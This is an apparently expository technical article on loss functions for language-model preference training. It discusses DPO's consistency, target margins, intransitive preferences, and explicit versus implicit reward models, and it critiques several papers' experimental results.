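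It is also doubtful whether the theorem covers language models. Mohri and Zhong argue that it does because these models are continuous, but elsewhere they describe the models' scores as unbounded. If a trainer can multiply all the scores by any constant, the gap between even slightly different scores can become arbitrarily large, and the condition about near-synonyms fails. Mohri and Zhong prove that DPO's loss is consistent in such a case, provided that the dataset is finite, no labels conflict and the model can separate the winners from the losers. The proof relies on gaps that grow without limit, which would make the preference probabilities useless by pushing them towards 0 or 1.

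None of this contradicts strict properness, which compares a prediction with the true probability, not with the best that a limited model can do. In the example with near-synonyms, the true probability is 1, which has an expected loss of 0, so the regret of a tie is 0.693 instead of 0.005. Log-loss regret measured this way bounds the excess ranking error of every model, limited or not. By Mey and Loog's bound, a predicted probability differs from the true one by at most the square root of half the regret. A misranked pair must therefore have a true probability within that distance of one half, so the excess ranking error is at most the square root of twice the regret, which is 0.10 for a regret of 0.005.

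### Target margins and the order of losses

Mohri and Zhong propose fixing this with a target margin. They first consider classes in which every model separates every pair by at least γ. A model that misranks a pair then has a gap of at most −γ, when a gap of at least γ was available. If the preference never varies, DPO's loss at −γ and its loss at γ differ by γ. The excess ranking error is therefore at most the excess loss divided by γ.

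A continuous model can't meet this requirement if its preference between two responses changes from one prompt to another, because the gap has to pass through zero on the way. Mohri and Zhong therefore put the margin in the loss instead, as SimPO does. Write φ for the original loss, so that a recorded win with gap d has a loss of φ(d − γ). Their bound becomes

excess ranking error ≤ (excess loss)/φ(−γ) + approximation gap.

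The approximation gap is large when the model cannot reach the margin. For the near-synonyms with γ = 1, the first term is 0.006 and the approximation gap is 0.994, so they add up to 1, which guarantees nothing. The margin therefore restores the guarantee only if the model can produce a large enough score difference. It also changes the link, so the ordinary sigmoid no longer gives the preference probability.

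To compare losses, they assume that a model's largest possible gap is K and calculate φ(K − γ)/φ(−γ). This ratio is the loss's upper bound on the ranking error of a model that gives every recorded winner a gap of K, so a lower ratio is better. The values below are for K = 1.

| Target margin | Hinge | Logistic | Squared hinge | Cubic hinge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
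| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Mohri and Zhong rank the cubic hinge first, followed by the squared hinge and IPO's squared loss, with the logistic loss below them. The steeper a loss is for badly misranked pairs, the more a gap of 1 reduces it. But the model in this calculation makes no ranking errors, so every figure in the table is a loose limit that gets looser as the margin grows.

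The cubic hinge would still provide probabilities. Without a margin, its loss is max(0, 1 − d)³, and the link formula gives η = (1 + d)²/((1 + d)² + (1 − d)²) for gaps d between −1 and 1. Each probability corresponds to a different gap, so the loss is strictly proper composite. For the blue-sky pair, the best gap is 0.21.

### Tests of the margin

In an experiment on Anthropic's dialogues with a margin of 1, Mohri and Zhong report a final ranking accuracy of 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. Their theory predicts this order. Human annotators disagree too often for a model to predict 99.7% of new choices, so they probably measured accuracy on pairs that the models had trained on.

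A fixed margin requires the same separation between responses that mean nearly the same thing as between very different ones. The paper's method, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning, which a separate model estimates. The paper compares methods by training Llama-3-8B on part of the UltraFeedback dataset and measuring the percentage of test pairs that each method ranks correctly. "Hardest" refers to the most ambiguous fifth of the pairs.

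| Method | Distinct responses | Similar responses | Hardest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 76.6 | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| SimPO | 78.0 | 72.2 | 65.0 |
| SA-DPO | 79.0 | 73.4 | 70.0 |

They also compared text generated by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. SA-DPO won 58.5% of comparisons against standard DPO, as judged automatically by PairRM. With only 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so SA-DPO was probably better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. They reported no such comparison with SimPO.

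A test on 100 artificial pairs of near-synonyms raises doubts about how SA-DPO works. The method was supposed to avoid creating false differences between such responses. Its loss fell to 0.003, while DPO's stalled at 0.17, and Mohri and Zhong count this as a success. But SA-DPO's average gap was 6.32 and DPO's was 1.70, which correspond to preference probabilities of 0.998 and 0.85. The gap should be close to 0 for two responses that mean the same thing, so both methods were wrong, and SA-DPO was further off.

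### Preferences that fit no reward scale

A model can also be limited because it gives each response a single reward. Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.7. The reward gaps between A and B, B and C, and C and A must add up to zero, so they can't all equal 0.85, the log-odds of 0.7.

The expected log loss is the same convex function of the gap for each pair, and the three gaps average to 0, so the average loss is lowest when every gap is 0. The model then predicts 0.5 for every pair. Its loss is 0.693, compared with 0.611 for the true probabilities, and more data cannot remove the difference. DPO would leave the policy equal to the reference policy, as it would if the annotators had tossed coins.

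For such cycles, Mohri and Zhong mention methods that classify pairs directly and then sort the responses with some randomness, but these methods do not use a reward model.

In the symmetric cycle, squared loss with a sigmoid also leads to 0.5. With other preferences, two proper losses can lead to different best fits. Suppose annotators choose A over B with probability 0.99, C over B with probability 0.7 and C over A with probability 0.6. There is no cycle, since C beats both A and B and A beats B. But a Bradley-Terry model can't match all three probabilities, because the first and third would require C to beat B more than 99% of the time. The table gives the best fits for both losses when the pairs are equally common and the inverse link is a sigmoid.

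| Pair | True probability | Log loss | Squared loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| C over B | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Log loss ranks A first and squared loss ranks C first, even though both are strictly proper and the calculation assumes unlimited data. With a sigmoid, squared loss corrects predictions far from one half more weakly than log loss does, so the close comparison between C and A has more influence under squared loss.

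Log loss is classification-calibrated but still puts this pair in the wrong order, because calibration, like properness, assumes that each gap can vary freely. The ranking C, A, B agrees with the majority on every pair, so it has the fewest errors. A developer who needs only a ranking would therefore do better here with a method that minimises ranking errors directly.

### Explicit and implicit preference models

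DPO and a separate reward network can both express Bradley-Terry probabilities, but they learn differently from the same data. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) call the reward network an *explicit* preference model and DPO's policy an *implicit* one. They trained both from the same Pythia starting model on choices simulated from known rewards. The explicit model's probabilities were closer to the true ones, and it was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 responses.

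Their explanation begins with an error bound. Suppose a trainer picks the model with the lowest log loss on n comparisons from a finite class of N models that includes the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared Hellinger distance between the predicted and true probabilities is at most

2 ln(N/δ)/n.

For a pair with true probability p and prediction q, this distance is (√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))². With a class of a million models, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0034, about the distance between probabilities of 0.70 and 0.75, and it is looser for larger classes.

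Neural networks don't form a finite class, and a looser bound doesn't prove that the error is larger. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the bound only as a guide and argue that the implicit class is richer. In Pythia-1.4B, the explicit model uses about 2,000 parameters to turn its internal state into a reward. The implicit model uses the language model's whole output layer, which has about 103 million parameters, and adds up the log ratios of all the tokens.

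They tested this by replacing every training label with a coin toss. The correct preference probability is then 0.5 for every pair, and predicting it gives a log loss of 0.693. The explicit model's training loss stayed near that value. DPO's fell almost to zero, so the policy had memorised the coin tosses. On new pairs with their original labels, DPO's loss rose well above that of random guessing, while the explicit model's did not.

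The test gives direct evidence that a language model can separate a dataset with one label per pair, as the argument about infinite gaps assumed. It used three passes through the data and ten times the learning rate of the ordinary DPO runs, so normal training probably memorises less. An explicit model did not memorise the labels under the same settings, but it might under others.

In DP3O, Zhang and colleagues train DPO on a mix of the recorded labels and soft labels, which are the explicit model's probabilities. If the explicit model is right, both kinds of label average to the true preference probability, so mixing them does not move the minimum. The table compares DP3O with other methods for Pythia-2.8B when some training labels are flipped. Each figure is the average of the win rates, in percent, against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred responses. In each of iterative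 DPO's three rounds, the policy writes new responses and the explicit model labels them.

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| rDPO | 58.3 | 55.0 | 37.1 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

Without added flips, iterative DPO had the highest win rate. That rate fell to 66.8% when the policy's own implicit model labelled the new responses instead, so the explicit model accounts for part of the advantage. Iterative DPO collapsed at 45% flips, probably because it turns the explicit model's unreliable predictions into definite winners and losers, whereas DP3O keeps them as probabilities close to one half.

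The simulated choices in these experiments followed Bradley-Terry. In a further test, a language model judge defined the true preferences, so the explicit model's Bradley-Terry assumption could be false. The explicit model predicted the judge's choice 82.4% of the time, but its calibration error was 0.24, so its rankings were much more reliable than its probabilities. A policy trained on its soft labels still beat the reference policy 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.8% for labels from a smaller language model trained to judge pairs, whose calibration error was 0.32.
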